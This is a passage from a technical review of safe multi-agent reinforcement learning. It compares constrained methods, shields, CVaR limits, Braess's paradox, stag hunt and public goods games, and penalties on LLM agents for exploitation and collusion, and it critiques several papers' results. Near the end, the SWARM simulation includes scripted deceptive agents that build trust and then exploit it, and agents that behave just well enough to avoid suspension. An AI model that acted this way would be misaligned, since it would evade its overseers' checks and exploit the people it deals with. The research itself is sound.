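Shangding Gu, Jakub Grudzien Kuba and others introduced the two standard methods, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, in 2021. MACPO changes the robots' policies in small steps and tries to keep every step within the limit. It uses a bound on how far the safety cost can rise, which Aydeniz, Marchesini and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration*, later extended to limits on a whole team. In words, the bound is

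new safety cost ≤ old safety cost + predicted change + ν × total change in the robots' policies

The constant ν, which covers the worst case, equals 4γ/(1 − γ)² times the largest change one joint action can make to the expected safety cost. At a discount factor γ of 0.99, 4γ/(1 − γ)² is 39,600, so a method that applied the bound literally could hardly change its policies. Practical versions replace the bound with approximations. Even so, in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Distributional Cost Critic and Maximum Entropy Optimization*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues blame MACPO's conservative updates for teams that settle too early on a safe but poor policy.

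MAPPO-Lagrangian adds an adjustable multiplier to MAPPO, a popular method for training teams without a limit on unsafe events. But the multiplier may barely change during training. Zhang, So and colleagues (2025) point out in *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* that the official code updates it with a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, so its starting value largely determines the result. In the warehouse, a team would always cross fast if its multiplier stayed at 19 and never if it stayed at 21.

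Patel and Truong compared both methods with their own, Co2PO, on four simulated running tasks. Several agents each control some of the joints of one robot, either a "cheetah" or an "ant", and the safety limit is 25 per episode. MAPPO and HAPPO, a related method, trained without any limit. These are the results at the end of training, averaged over the four tasks:

| Method | Return | Safety cost |
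|---|---|---|
| HAPPO, no limit | 2,534 | 536 |
| MAPPO, no limit | 2,330 | 525 |
| Co2PO | 1,621 | 12.3 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 1,482 | 1.5 |
| MACPO | 663 | 6.9 |

MAPPO-Lagrangian's return was 848 lower than MAPPO's, but this is a poor estimate of how much a limit of 25 unsafe events reduces return, because the team had only 1.5. If allowing slightly more unsafe events would have raised its return, the team could have earned more within the limit. MACPO's return was 819 lower again, less than half of MAPPO-Lagrangian's, and it had more unsafe events, so the limit cannot explain the gap between the two.

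Co2PO's advantage seems to come from communication. Each agent predicts the risk of an unsafe event in the next few steps. If the risk is high enough, it posts a short message on a shared blackboard, with a summary of its state, its intention and whether it will give way. The other agents read up to three messages before they act. When Patel and Truong removed the blackboard, the best return within the limit fell from 2,054 to 1,907 on one cheetah task and from 1,468 to 1,365 on one ant task, about the same as MAPPO-Lagrangian's 1,904 and 1,374. Agents that posted at every step also did worse, reaching only 1,915 and 1,284.

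Co2PO is also less safe during training. On the four tasks, its average safety cost per episode peaked at between 126 and 154, five or six times the limit, whereas MAPPO-Lagrangian's never exceeded 4. These violations do no harm in simulation, but they would if the team learned on real robots, and neither column of the table would include that harm.

Another of Patel and Truong's tasks, in which ants have to reach goals, shows how much returns can differ when the limit has no effect. All five methods had a safety cost of zero at every evaluation, which contradicts Patel and Truong's statement that no method met the limit on any goal task. Still, MAPPO finished with a return of 2.4, MAPPO-Lagrangian with 6.1 and MACPO with 0.1. MAPPO-Lagrangian's return was more than double MAPPO's, but this is not evidence that the limit raised returns, because neither team ever came near it.

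### When the limit is zero

A designer may want no collisions at all, but the usual way of adjusting the multiplier works badly when d = 0. Safety costs are never negative, so a team can meet a limit of zero but not go below it. Every violation therefore raises λ, and nothing lowers it. This would be harmless in the warehouse, since any λ above 20 leads the team to cross slowly. In a neural network, though, a larger λ also makes the update after each violation larger. Zhang and colleagues describe how training then becomes unstable and performance drops sharply.

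Their method, Def-MARL, avoids multiplying anything by λ. It works with a target instead:

1. Choose a target return.
2. Train the team to minimise the larger of two numbers: its worst safety violation at any moment, and the amount by which its return falls short of the target.
3. If the team can bring both numbers to zero or below, the target is achievable. Use the highest achievable target.

In the warehouse, the robots cannot safely meet a target of 10, because crossing fast is sometimes unsafe and crossing slowly earns only 6. They can meet a target of 6 by crossing slowly. The calculation subtracts the target, so a high target does not make the updates larger. Def-MARL trains the robots on many random targets. When they act, each robot picks the highest target that its own estimate of safety allows.

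Zhang and colleagues compared Def-MARL on eight simulated tasks with MAPPO-Lagrangian, under several settings, and with fixed penalties for unsafe behaviour. With small penalties, agents performed the tasks well but often violated the safety constraints, while with large ones they were safe but performed poorly. Def-MARL used the same settings throughout, and was about as safe as the safest alternatives while performing the tasks about as well as the unsafe ones.

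The clearest case is a task in which three agents must pass through a narrow corridor and cover three goals. With a small penalty or a small starting multiplier, the agents left one agent behind. With a large value of either, they stayed safe but ignored the goals. Def-MARL's agents covered all three goals safely, so the task can be completed under the safety rule, and the failures under large penalties came from the penalties. Zhang and colleagues say that Def-MARL reached the global optimum, but they infer this from the agents' final positions. Avoiding collisions may still have slowed the team.

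Def-MARL can add a safety margin, because the network's estimate of what is safe may be wrong. The robots apply the margin only when they act, so it needs no retraining. In a task where three agents form a line, 93.4% of agents stayed safe without the margin, at a task cost of 0.102 (lower is better). With the largest margin, all of them stayed safe and the task cost was 0.127. Part of this increase comes from preventing real violations and part from guarding against errors in the estimate, but the experiment cannot separate the two. The spread between runs was also larger than the increase.

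The same problem appeared on real drones when Zhang and colleagues compared Def-MARL with planners that compute the drones' movements as they fly. Two drones had to keep a moving target in view without entering a zone around it. Def-MARL and a central planner both stayed safe in all 16 runs, but the central planner's drones lost sight of the target for an average of 206 time steps, versus 85.5 for Def-MARL. The central planner moved only the nearer drone, a poor solution that the safety rule did not require.

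### Exploration, and limits for each robot

A limit can also prevent a team from discovering good behaviour that the limit permits. This is likely in cooperative tasks, because a useful action may bring no benefit until a robot's teammates do their part. In an extreme case, Aydeniz and colleagues trained teams under a limit on collisions in two simulated games with moving opponents. Some teams learned early on to stand still, which avoided collisions but failed the task.

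A common remedy, a bonus for random actions, can hurt performance because random actions also cause collisions. Aydeniz and colleagues trained six simulated rovers that score only when several of them observe the same point of interest at once. Under a strict limit on collisions, rovers with this bonus kept breaking the limit, so their multipliers kept growing, and they performed worst. Rovers without the bonus kept collisions low but found few good joint behaviours.

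Aydeniz and colleagues propose E2C, which instead gives a robot a bonus for observations unlike those it has made before in the episode. In the simpler version, the bonus is 1 divided by the number of times the robot has made that observation. E2C rovers had slightly more collisions than rovers without a bonus but earned much more reward. Both had the same limit, so the difference came from exploration.

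In general, the E2C rovers earned about as much reward as a team that trained with MAPPO and no limit, with half the unsafe events. But only the E2C rovers received the bonus for new observations, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the limit. The gain from better exploration could have offset a loss from the limit, and the unconstrained team might have earned much more with the same bonus.

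Aydeniz and colleagues also asked whether each robot should have its own limit or the team should have a joint one. Suppose a team may cause 0.1 near-collisions in total. Robot A earns 20 for each near-collision it risks, and robot B earns 40. If each has a limit of 0.05, the team gains 0.05 × 20 + 0.05 × 40 = 3. With a joint limit, B can use all of it, and the team gains 0.1 × 40 = 4. If the team's safety cost is the sum of the robots' costs, any joint policy that meets the separate limits also meets the joint limit, so the best return under the joint limit is never lower.

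The joint limit applies to the sum of near-collisions, however they are divided between the robots. B now causes all of them, which matters if B is the robot that works near people. Separate limits protect whoever is close to each robot but reduce the return by one unit.

In the rover experiments, each robot's separate limit was the team's limit divided by the number of robots. Joint limits led to higher returns than separate limits as the teams grew, up to ten rovers. In the games with opponents, the type of limit made no significant difference. The rover result fits the argument but could have other explanations. Under a joint limit, the learner estimates safety costs from all the robots' observations, while under separate limits it estimates each robot's cost from that robot's observations alone. The two types of limit also may not permit the same number of collisions. Each safety cost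 is 0 or 1 at each step, so from the definitions, a collision between two rovers seems to count once under a joint limit but once for each rover under separate limits.

### Changing the penalty without retraining

To measure how much the limit itself reduces the team's total reward, we would ideally change only the weight the team gives to safety. Training a separate team at each limit also changes how the teams explore and may change how well they learn. The method of Amaya-Corredor and colleagues comes closer because it can vary the penalty after training.

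The agents must spread out to cover a set of landmarks without overlapping. For each pair of agents, a shared network learns to estimate future reward and future collisions. To choose actions, the method adds the reward estimate to λ times the collision estimate, which is negative when the network predicts collisions. Suppose action A has a reward estimate of 10 and a collision estimate of −5, and action B has estimates of 9 and −1. The agents choose A if λ is below 0.25 and B if it is above. They choose a joint action using a coordination graph, in which they exchange messages about how much each option is worth to each pair.

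A designer can thus train one team and then try many values of λ. The table gives the average number of overlapping pairs per step, and coverage, which is the share of landmarks with an agent nearby at the end:

| λ | 3 agents: collisions | 3 agents: coverage | 10 agents: collisions | 10 agents: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0055 | 47.6% | 0.122 | 27.1% |
| 0.2 | 0.0037 | 46.2% | 0.107 | 27.6% |
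| 1 | 0.0034 | 17.5% | 0.053 | 21.8% |
| 2 | 0.0030 | 8.3% | 0.034 | 12.2% |
| 10 | 0.0022 | 1.3% | 0.016 | 0.5% |

With ten agents, raising λ from 0.2 to 1 lowered coverage by about 1 point for each reduction of 0.01 in collisions. Raising it from 1 to 2 lowered coverage by about 5 points for the same reduction. Each further reduction loses more coverage as collisions become rarer, as the inequality for V(d) implies it must for the best policies.

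These teams' policies are not the best possible, though, and the figures at high λ probably overstate how much performance must be given up for safety. The second network estimates collisions as if the agents will consider only reward from the next step on, so its estimates are too high. At large λ, the agents move erratically to avoid these wrongly predicted collisions. With three agents, raising λ from 0.2 to 1 cut coverage by 29 points and barely changed the number of collisions. The results also come from only two training runs.

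Amaya-Corredor and colleagues name several sources of error in the learned values that have nothing to do with the limit. Looking only at pairs misses some interactions, messages may fail to find the best joint action, the data are finite, and a network cannot represent every value exactly. They prove a bound in which these errors add up. (Their guarantee for the multiplier doesn't cover the experiments, because it assumes that some policy keeps strictly below the limit, and here the limit is zero.)

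They report that, at any level of safety, their method does at least as well as every alternative, including MAPPO-Lagrangian. This holds by a wide margin for three agents, although the text gives coverage of 70–82% and no coverage figure in the results table exceeds 47.6%. Most of the advantage comes from better learning. Even when their three agents gave safety no weight in choosing actions (λ = 0), they had fewer collisions than MAPPO-Lagrangian's (0.0055 against 0.0067 for the safer of its two settings) and almost five times the coverage. The claim is too strong for ten agents, because one plain MAPPO team covered 17.4% of landmarks with 0.039 collisions, and no value of λ that they tried does as well on both measures.

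None of these papers reports the best return attainable without a safety limit, so none measures how much the limit lowers the best attainable return. A trained team's expected return shows only that the best attainable return is at least that high. On one cheetah task, for example, Patel and Truong's MAPPO team earned 3,068 without a limit, and Co2PO earned 2,018 within the limit. The difference of 1,050 is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the loss, because either optimum could be much higher. To measure the loss, researchers would need a game small enough to solve exactly, both with the limit and without it.

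### Rare accidents under an average limit

Most of these methods limit the average safety cost, but a single episode can still be much worse than the average. If the limit is 25, a team with a safety cost of 24 in every episode meets it, and so does a team with a cost of 0 in 99 episodes out of 100 and 2,400 in the other one. A designer would want to distinguish between these teams if, for example, the first brushes against shelves and the second occasionally destroys the warehouse.

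Liu and colleagues do this with conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance that averages the cost over the worst fraction ω of cases. For the team that causes the occasional disaster, the average cost is 24 over all episodes, 240 over the worst 10% and 2,400 over the worst 1%. The steady team's average is 24 in all three cases.

A limit on CVaR is at least as strict as the same limit on the average, because the average over the worst cases is at least as high as the average over all cases. The CVaR limit can therefore lower the best attainable return but not raise it. In the warehouse, suppose a fast crossing has a 20% chance of causing one near-collision. If the team crosses fast a quarter of the time, the average number of near-collisions per crossing is 0.05, but the average over the worst 10% of crossings is 0.5. To bring that down to 0.05, the team can cross fast at most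 2.5% of the time, which lowers its return from 7 to 6.1. If no near-collisions are allowed, the team can never cross fast, and its return is 6.

Liu and colleagues built a training method, WCMASAC, on this measure and tested it on six running tasks with a speed limit. They compared it with a version that keeps most of the learner but limits the average cost instead. WCMASAC had lower safety costs on most of the tasks. In a separate test, making the method more cautious by shrinking ω improved safety but lowered returns.

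However, they compare the methods by average cost per episode, the measure they criticise. A lower average does not show that the worst episodes became milder or rarer. Showing that would require comparing the distributions of costs, or at least their upper ends. Their results for MACPO also show that comparing methods across papers can be unreliable. In their experiments, MACPO exceeded the limit on five of the six tasks. Patel and Truong tested it on four of the same tasks, where it stayed far below the limit on three and exceeded it by only 0.29 on the fourth.

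## Stag hunts and public goods: restrictions that raise the total

When each agent pursues its own reward, the group can fall short of its highest possible total reward, even if every agent learns perfectly. A restriction can then raise the total by changing which actions are in each agent's interest.

### Closing a road

In 1968, the mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that a new road can lengthen every driver's journey. Braess, Nagurney and Wakolbinger (2005), in *On a Paradox of Traffic Planning*, translated his paper into English. A common illustration has 4,000 drivers who travel from Start to End, through either A or B:

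| Road | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Start to A | number of drivers on the road ÷ 100 |
| A to End | 45 |
| Start to B | 45 |
| B to End | number of drivers on the road ÷ 100 |

At equilibrium, 2,000 drivers go each way, and each needs 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

Now a link road opens between A and B that takes no time to drive. Even if all 4,000 drivers go to B by way of A, they get there in 40 minutes, while the direct road takes 45. Likewise, going from A to End through B takes at most 40 minutes instead of 45. The route Start–A–B–End is therefore quickest whatever the other drivers do, so everyone takes it and needs 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. A driver who switched back to an old route would need 85.

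Closing the link saves every driver 15 minutes and lowers total travel time from 320,000 minutes to 260,000. Since every driver gains, this is an improvement however we weigh one driver's time against another's.

The closure still makes the best attainable total slightly worse. With the link open, a planner could send 500 drivers over it and 1,750 along each of the old routes. The 500 would each take 45 minutes and the other 3,500 would each take 67.5, for a total of 258,750 minutes. Closing the link adds 1,250 minutes to this best total, but it also removes the 61,250-minute gap between the best total and the one drivers reach when they choose their own routes, so they save 60,000 minutes overall. Drivers would not keep to the planner's assignment on their own, because anyone with a 67.5-minute journey could save time by using the link.

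Ruhr-University Bochum's *A Paradox on Traffic Networks* calls the result counterintuitive rather than a real paradox, and attributes it to the difference between an equilibrium and an optimum. Whether closing the link helps depends on the number of drivers. With 2,000, the link shortens each journey from 55 minutes to 40, so closing it would hurt everyone. In this network, closing the link helps with between 3,000 and 9,000 drivers. With more than 9,000, the roads that slow down with traffic are so busy that nobody uses the link anyway.

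The Virtual Center for Supernetworks' *The Braess Paradox* gives two real examples. Traffic in New York improved when the city closed 42nd Street, and traffic in Stuttgart worsened after a new road opened and recovered only when the city removed it. The New York example is weak evidence, because the closure was temporary, for Earth Day in 1990, and some people may have left their cars at home. To confirm the paradox, we would need to know that the same journeys took less time.

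An extra option can't hurt an agent that acts alone, because the agent can ignore it. In a group, other agents may use the option, which can hurt even those who ignore it. Removing an option can therefore help a group of self-interested agents in two ways. In Braess's network and the prisoner's dilemma, removing the tempting option makes the good outcome an equilibrium, which it wasn't before. In other games, the good outcome is already an equilibrium, and the restriction removes a worse one where the agents would otherwise settle.

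### How a shield changes a policy

A designer can impose restrictions like these with a shield. ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, built shields for whole teams as follows:

1. The designer writes the safety rule in temporal logic and supplies a rough model of the environment, with just enough detail to predict violations.
2. An algorithm finds all the states from which the team can keep to the rule for ever.
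3. During training, the shield checks each joint action that the agents choose. If the action keeps them within those states, it goes ahead.
4. If not, the shield substitutes a joint action that does, changes as few agents' actions as possible, and penalises each agent whose action it changed.

For example, suppose two robots stand next to each other in a corridor. If one tries to move into the other's cell while the other stays still, the shield keeps the first robot where it is and gives it a penalty of 1. With only a penalty for collisions, the robots would have to collide during training to learn to avoid it. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues report that their shields kept the agents safe throughout training without making the learned policies worse. The computation needed for a single shield grows exponentially with the number of agents, so they also tried using several smaller shields that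 each cover some of the agents.

Chatterji and Acar (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use a softer kind, which earlier researchers had developed for single agents. A probabilistic shield makes unsafe actions less likely, in proportion to their risk:

π⁺(a | s) = π(a | s) × P(safe | s, a) / P(safe | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the agent would choose action a in state s, and P(safe | s, a) is the probability that this action is safe. P(safe | s) is the average safety of the agent's choices, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

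Suppose an agent chooses action A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time. A is safe with probability 0.25, and B is always safe. The average safety is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.4. The shield lowers the probability of A to 0.8 × 0.25 / 0.4 = 0.5 and raises that of B to 0.5, so the average safety rises to 0.625.

The shielded policy is never less safe than the original. If p is the probability that the chosen action is safe, its average is E[p] before shielding and E[p²]/E[p] afterwards, which is at least as large because E[p²] is at least the square of E[p]. But the shield improves safety only when some actions are safer than others. If A and B are both safe with probability 0.1, it changes nothing. This contradicts Chatterji and Acar's claim that shielding makes a group strictly safer whenever some agent's original policy violates its shield.

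A probabilistic shield can also ban an action by giving it no chance of being safe. If it bans every action except one, the agent must take the remaining one.

### The stag hunt

In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together, or each can settle for a hare. Chatterji and Acar's figures imply these payoffs for one hunter:

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | 5 | −1 |
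| Hunt hare | 3 | 2 |

It is an equilibrium for both agents to hunt stag, with a total reward of 10, and also for both to hunt hare, with a total of 4. Hunting stag is better for an agent only if its partner hunts stag more than 60% of the time. Against a partner who picks at random, hunting stag yields an average reward of 2 and hunting hare yields 2.5, so learners have a reason to drift towards hare, as in Garrido-Merchán's penalty game.

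Chatterji and Acar trained pairs of agents that learned independently, over episodes of 25 rounds. They tested two shields, one that forbids hunting hare and one that steers each agent towards hunting stag 60% of the time. If both agents hunt stag exactly 60% of the time, neither gains by changing, so this mixture is a third equilibrium. The results are averages over five training runs:

| Shield | Reward per agent per round | Agents hunted stag |
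|---|---|---|
| None | 1.99 | 1% of the time |
| Forbids hare | 5.00 | 100% |
| Steers towards 60% stag | 2.63 | 58% |

Banning hare hunting raised the total reward from about 4 per round to 10. The ban doesn't lower the best possible total, because that total comes from hunting stag together. Training agents wasn't necessary to show this. The game has only two actions, so an agent that can't hunt hare has to hunt stag, and the reward of 5.00 per agent follows from the payoffs.

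Chatterji and Acar use the word "safe" broadly, as the third row shows. The shield in that row treats an action as unsafe to the extent that the agent's recent behaviour differs from the 60% mixture. Two agents that follow the mixture perfectly make different choices in 48% of rounds, and in each of those rounds the agent that hunts stag alone loses 1.

They also tested a game called Centipede, in which two players take turns to continue or stop while a pot of money grows. Whoever stops gets half the pot plus 1, and the other player gets half minus 1. If nobody stops, they split the final pot equally. Independent learners usually stopped early, and pairs trained by one method (PPO) earned 43 per agent on average, with very large differences between pairs. A shield that forbids stopping raised this to 100.5, the most that equal sharing allows. Exploration was part of the problem, because two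 players acting at random get through any given round only a quarter of the time and so rarely see the large pots.

With the payoffs Chatterji and Acar used in Centipede, the last player earns 100.5 whether it stops or continues. Playing to the end is therefore an equilibrium as well as stopping at once, which they present as the equilibrium. As in the stag hunt, the shield moved the agents from a poor equilibrium to a good one by determining every move.

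### Hunting on a grid

Agents have more to learn in the grid version of the stag hunt. Two agents move around a 25-cell grid containing one stag and two plants. If both reach the stag at the same moment, each earns 10, but an agent that attacks it alone loses 2. An agent that picks a plant earns 2. Episodes last 200 steps.

A weak shield applies only near the stag and directs the agents to attack when both are next to it. A strong shield directs each agent to go towards the stag, wait beside it until the other agent arrives, and then attack.

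| Shield | Return in evaluation | Plants | Stags | Solo attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 18.7 | 0.1 | 5.5 |
| Weak | 80 | 18.7 | 12.8 | 14.3 |
| Strong | 393 | 11.3 | 77.3 | 11.1 |

The last three columns are averages per training episode. The rewards imply that the returns are averages per agent, so the pair's totals are about 32, 160 and 786. They also imply that each joint kill counts twice under "Stags", once for each hunter.

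The weak shield is more interesting because it leaves the agents to find their own way to the stag. It raised the return fivefold without reducing the number of plants they picked, although the spread in returns was large (80 ± 38). The strong shield raised the return much further, but it also supplied most of the strategy. Comparing it with unshielded agents that had learned from examples of the same strategy would help separate the effect of the restriction from that of the advice.

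Both shields at least doubled the number of solo attacks, the closest thing to an accident in this game. Agents that pursue stags more often also end up facing them alone more often. Mean safety was still about 95%, because it measures how well the agents follow the rules for hunting together. The extra solo attacks are acceptable if the only harm is the 2-point loss, which the return already includes. If a solo attack injured someone outside the game, the shield would increase both the agents' total reward and the harm.

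### When forced cooperation lowers the total

The public goods game is a good test of these shields because cooperation is not always best for the group. Suppose five players each have one coin, which they can keep or put into a common pot. The game multiplies the pot by f and divides it equally among all five. Contributing a coin changes the group's total payoff by f − 1, but the contributor's own payoff by only f/5 − 1.

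| Multiplier f | Total if all keep | Total if all contribute | A self-interested player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 2.5 | keeps |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | keeps |
| 1.5 | 5 | 7.5 | keeps |
| 2.5 | 5 | 12.5 | keeps |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | doesn't mind |
| 7.5 | 5 | 37.5 | contributes |

A shield that forces every player to contribute raises the total reward from 5 to 12.5 when the multiplier is 2.5, but halves the total when the multiplier is 0.5. At 7.5 the shield makes no difference, because the players would contribute anyway. Whether the shield helps therefore depends on the multiplier, which is not part of its rule.

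Chatterji and Acar trained groups of five agents at these six multipliers, with the multiplier varying randomly around its average from round to round. They forced between none and all of the agents to contribute. With average multipliers between 1 and 5, rewards rose as they forced more agents to contribute. At 0.5, mean reward fell. They describe this loss as coming "with the benefit of the agents instead cooperating", but in this game cooperation at a low multiplier destroys coins, so it is a benefit only if we value contributing for its own sake.

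In groups whose agents all shared one neural network, shielding a few agents made the others contribute more too, because training on the shielded agents' behaviour changed the shared network. This happened even at a multiplier of 0.5, where contributing lowers the total reward, so a harmful rule also changed the behaviour of agents it did not cover.

Shielding only part of a group affects how the total is divided. If the multiplier is 2.5 and the shield forces one agent to contribute while the other four keep their coins, the pot pays each agent 0.5. The total rises from 5 to 6.5, but the shielded agent ends up with 0.5 instead of 1, while each of the others gets 1.5. If two agents are shielded, they break even, and if three or more are shielded, they gain from the rule.

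A more careful shield can also lower rewards. In a two-player version, Chatterji and Acar's shield estimated the average multiplier from experience and steered the agents to contribute if the estimate was at least 1. When the average was 0.5, the agents correctly learned to keep their money. They still earned slightly less than unshielded agents, which could respond to each round and take advantage of the occasional high multiplier.

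### Banning the risky action

The shields in these games raise the total when the designer already knows which behaviour is best for the group and writes it into the rule. Chatterji and Acar are open about this. They define a safe agent as one that satisfies a set of formal rules, which may describe social norms or an equilibrium instead of anything harmful. Their experiments are evidence that a shield can steer agents towards a chosen equilibrium, but much weaker evidence about rules meant to prevent accidents, like the collision rule of ElSayed-Aly and colleagues.

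In the stag hunt, a rule against risk would have the opposite effect to their shield. Hunting stag is the only action that can lose points, so a cautious designer might well forbid it. The agents would then have to hunt hare, and the highest total they could reach would fall from 10 to 4.

An experiment could easily miss this loss. Chatterji and Acar's unshielded agents hunted hare 99% of the time and earned 1.99 each per round, while agents that could not hunt stag would earn 2.00. Anyone who compared the two groups would conclude that the ban does not reduce reward, although it rules out the outcome that pays 5 each. The ban barely changes the learned outcome only because the unshielded agents had not learned to hunt stag.

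A softer rule can produce the same result gradually. Suppose two agents would each choose stag or hare with equal probability, and a probabilistic shield counts stag as unsafe if the partner hunts hare. Hare is then always safe, and stag's probability of being safe equals the partner's latest probability of hunting stag.

1. At first each agent hunts stag with probability 1/2, so the shield gives stag a safety of 1/2.
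2. Reweighting lowers the probability of stag to (1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/3.
3. Because both agents now hunt stag less often, the shield rates stag as less safe, and the next update gives 1/4, then 1/5, and so on towards zero.

When one agent hunts stag less often out of caution, hunting stag becomes riskier for the other. Each update is a correct response to the current risk, but the agents still end up in the equilibrium with the lower total reward.

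### Penalties for exploitation, collusion and outside harm

A designer can also leave every action available and charge for harmful behaviour, without specifying the best joint action in advance. Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda (2026), in *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies*, tried this with two small language models, Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen 3.5-4B. Their objective is

J = u − λ_e e − λ_c c − λ_x x

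Here u is the agent's own payoff, e measures how much adversarial opponents gain at the agent's expense, c measures harmful collusion with a willing partner, and x measures a wider harm that depends on the game. The λs are the penalty weights.

Each model first learned to imitate scripted strategies and was then trained on the objective by reinforcement learning. The arrows below go from the original model to the imitation stage to the penalised stage. For Qwen in poker, the last figure comes from the checkpoint where adversarial opponents gained nothing.

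| Game | Model | Own payoff | Wider cost x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Gemma | 2.74 → 2.72 → 2.75 | 0.16 → 0.15 → 0.16 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Qwen | 1.64 → 1.77 → 2.38 | 0.15 → 0.28 → 0.26 |
| Auction | Gemma | 0.51 → 0.65 → 0.75 | 0.38 → 0.21 → 0.21 |
| Auction | Qwen | 0.51 → 0.54 → 0.56 | 0.49 → 0.34 → 0.26 |
| Negotiation, several items | Gemma | 6.04 → 7.05 → 10.93 | 0.70 → 0.56 → 0.60 |
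| Negotiation, one item | Qwen | 1.08 → 1.75 → 2.17 | 0.70 → 0.57 → 0.60 |
| Kuhn poker | Gemma | −0.26 → 0.00 → 0.25 | – |
| Kuhn poker | Qwen | 0.03 → −0.11 → −0.27 | – |

Payoffs rose in most cases, but the experiment cannot show whether the penalties helped the agents themselves, because Arumugam and colleagues did not train any agents on payoff alone. Reinforcement learning usually raises payoffs, and the penalties could have added to that gain or reduced it.

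The penalties may not have affected training. The agent plays several games against the same opponent, and the method reinforces the moves that scored above the average of those games. If two games pay 3 and 1, subtracting a penalty of 2 from both gives 1 and −1. The first game is still 1 above the average and the second 1 below, so the agent learns exactly what it would have learned without the penalty. Arumugam and colleagues say they avoid this problem by measuring exploitation separately in each game, but their published algorithm calculates one penalty per opponent and subtracts it from every game. If their code does the same, the agents effectively learned from payoff alone.

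The safety scores are also hard to interpret because they are values of J, which includes the payoff. In negotiation, Gemma's score rose from −0.32 to 2.19, even though adversarial opponents' gains from exploiting Gemma also rose slightly, from 0.06 to 0.14. In poker, the weights on collusion and wider cost are zero, so if nobody exploits an agent, its score should have the same sign as its payoff. Gemma's final payoff is positive and its exploitation is zero, but its reported score is −0.38.

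The main results also pair each model with the negotiation game that suited it better. In the other pairings, exploitation by adversarial opponents rose after training, from 0 to 2.00 for Gemma and from 0.78 to 2.86 for Qwen. Qwen's payoff also fell, from 6.71 to 5.94.

Qwen probably did not reach equilibrium play in Kuhn poker, although Arumugam and colleagues say it did against the adversaries in their pool. An equilibrium strategy loses at most 1/18 of a chip per hand on average against any opponent, and Qwen lost 0.27. Its payoff fell as exploitation reached zero, which looks like a direct trade of payoff for safety, but more likely the two adversarial strategies in the test failed to exploit its mistakes.

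All these payoffs belong to one agent playing against scripted opponents, so they are not totals. In poker, the players' total is zero whatever the agents learn. The closest measure to a total is the wider cost in the prisoner's dilemma, which is how far joint welfare falls below its maximum. For Qwen, this shortfall grew from 0.15 to 0.26 while its own payoff rose, possibly because it learned to stop cooperating with defectors. The payoffs are the same as in the first prisoner's dilemma above, so defecting against a defector gains the agent 1 but lowers the pair's total from 5 to 2.

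## Simulated agent societies under governance rules

If a designer charges agents for harm and they behave exactly as before, their total payoff still falls by the amount of the charge. The rule then looks harmful although no useful activity has stopped. This seems to have happened in the 2026 simulation SWARM (System-Wide Assessment of Risk in Multi-agent systems). Its developers report that several governance rules sharply reduced total welfare without making the agents safer. They also give the payoff equations, so we can check how much of the loss comes from the charges rather than from lost activity.

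### Agents, payoffs and rules

The agents propose interactions to one another, such as trades or joint tasks, and accept or refuse the proposals they receive. In the main experiments, most of them follow fixed scripts:

- Honest agents cooperate and do their tasks diligently.
- Opportunistic agents go for the highest immediate payoff and put in less effort.
- Deceptive agents build up trust and then exploit it.
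- Adversarial agents try to do as much harm as possible. An adaptive version behaves well for a while after a suspension, then starts again.
- Cautious agents deal only with partners that have a clean record.
- Threshold dancers behave just well enough to avoid suspension.

The simulation doesn't label an interaction as simply good or bad. It combines four signals (progress on the task, rework, rejections by a verifier, and engagement) into a score v between −1 and 1, and turns the score into a probability that the interaction is beneficial:

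p = 1 / (1 + e^(−2v))

Toxicity is the average of 1 − p over all accepted interactions. A perfect score of 1 gives a p of 0.88, so toxicity cannot fall below 0.12. In the results below, it lies between 0.29 and 0.36, so small differences matter.

An interaction creates a surplus for the two parties and an expected harm to the wider system:

- surplus S = p × s⁺ − (1 − p) × s⁻
- harm E = (1 − p) × h

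Here s⁺ is the gain from a good outcome, s⁻ is the loss from a bad one, and h is the size of the harm. The two parties then receive

- initiator: θS − τ − C_a − ρE + w × r_a
- partner: (1 − θ)S + τ − C_b − ρE + w × r_b

The initiator's share of the surplus is θ, and τ is a payment from the initiator to the partner. C_a and C_b are taxes and other penalties, r_a and r_b are the two reputations, and w is the weight of reputation. The harm charge ρ is the share of E that each party pays. The equations allow a different charge for each party, but the experiments use the same charge for both.

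When we add the two payoffs, the payment τ cancels out, because one agent pays it to the other. Taxes and harm charges don't cancel, because the equations have no term for whoever receives them. Harm enters the total only through the charge, so when ρ = 0 the total leaves harm out, like the total for outcome P in the earlier example with an outsider.

Suppose p = 0.7, s⁺ = 2, s⁻ = 1 and h = 2, and the parties share the surplus equally. The surplus is 1.4 − 0.3 = 1.1 and the expected harm is 0.6. Ignoring taxes and reputation, the payoffs are:

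| Harm charge ρ | Each agent | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1 | −0.05 | −0.1 |

The surplus minus the harm is 0.5, which equals the sum of rewards at ρ = 0.5. At ρ = 1, each party's reward is reduced by the whole harm, so the sum subtracts the harm twice.

Besides the harm charge, the designer can use several rules that the developers call levers. One is a tax, which SWARM's project page, *System-Wide Assessment of Risk in Multi-agent Systems*, describes as a percentage deducted from payoffs. Random audits review some of the agents' behaviour. Reputation decay lowers every agent's reputation by a fixed fraction each round. A "circuit breaker" suspends any agent whose recent toxicity is above a threshold.

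### The 40% loss under strict governance

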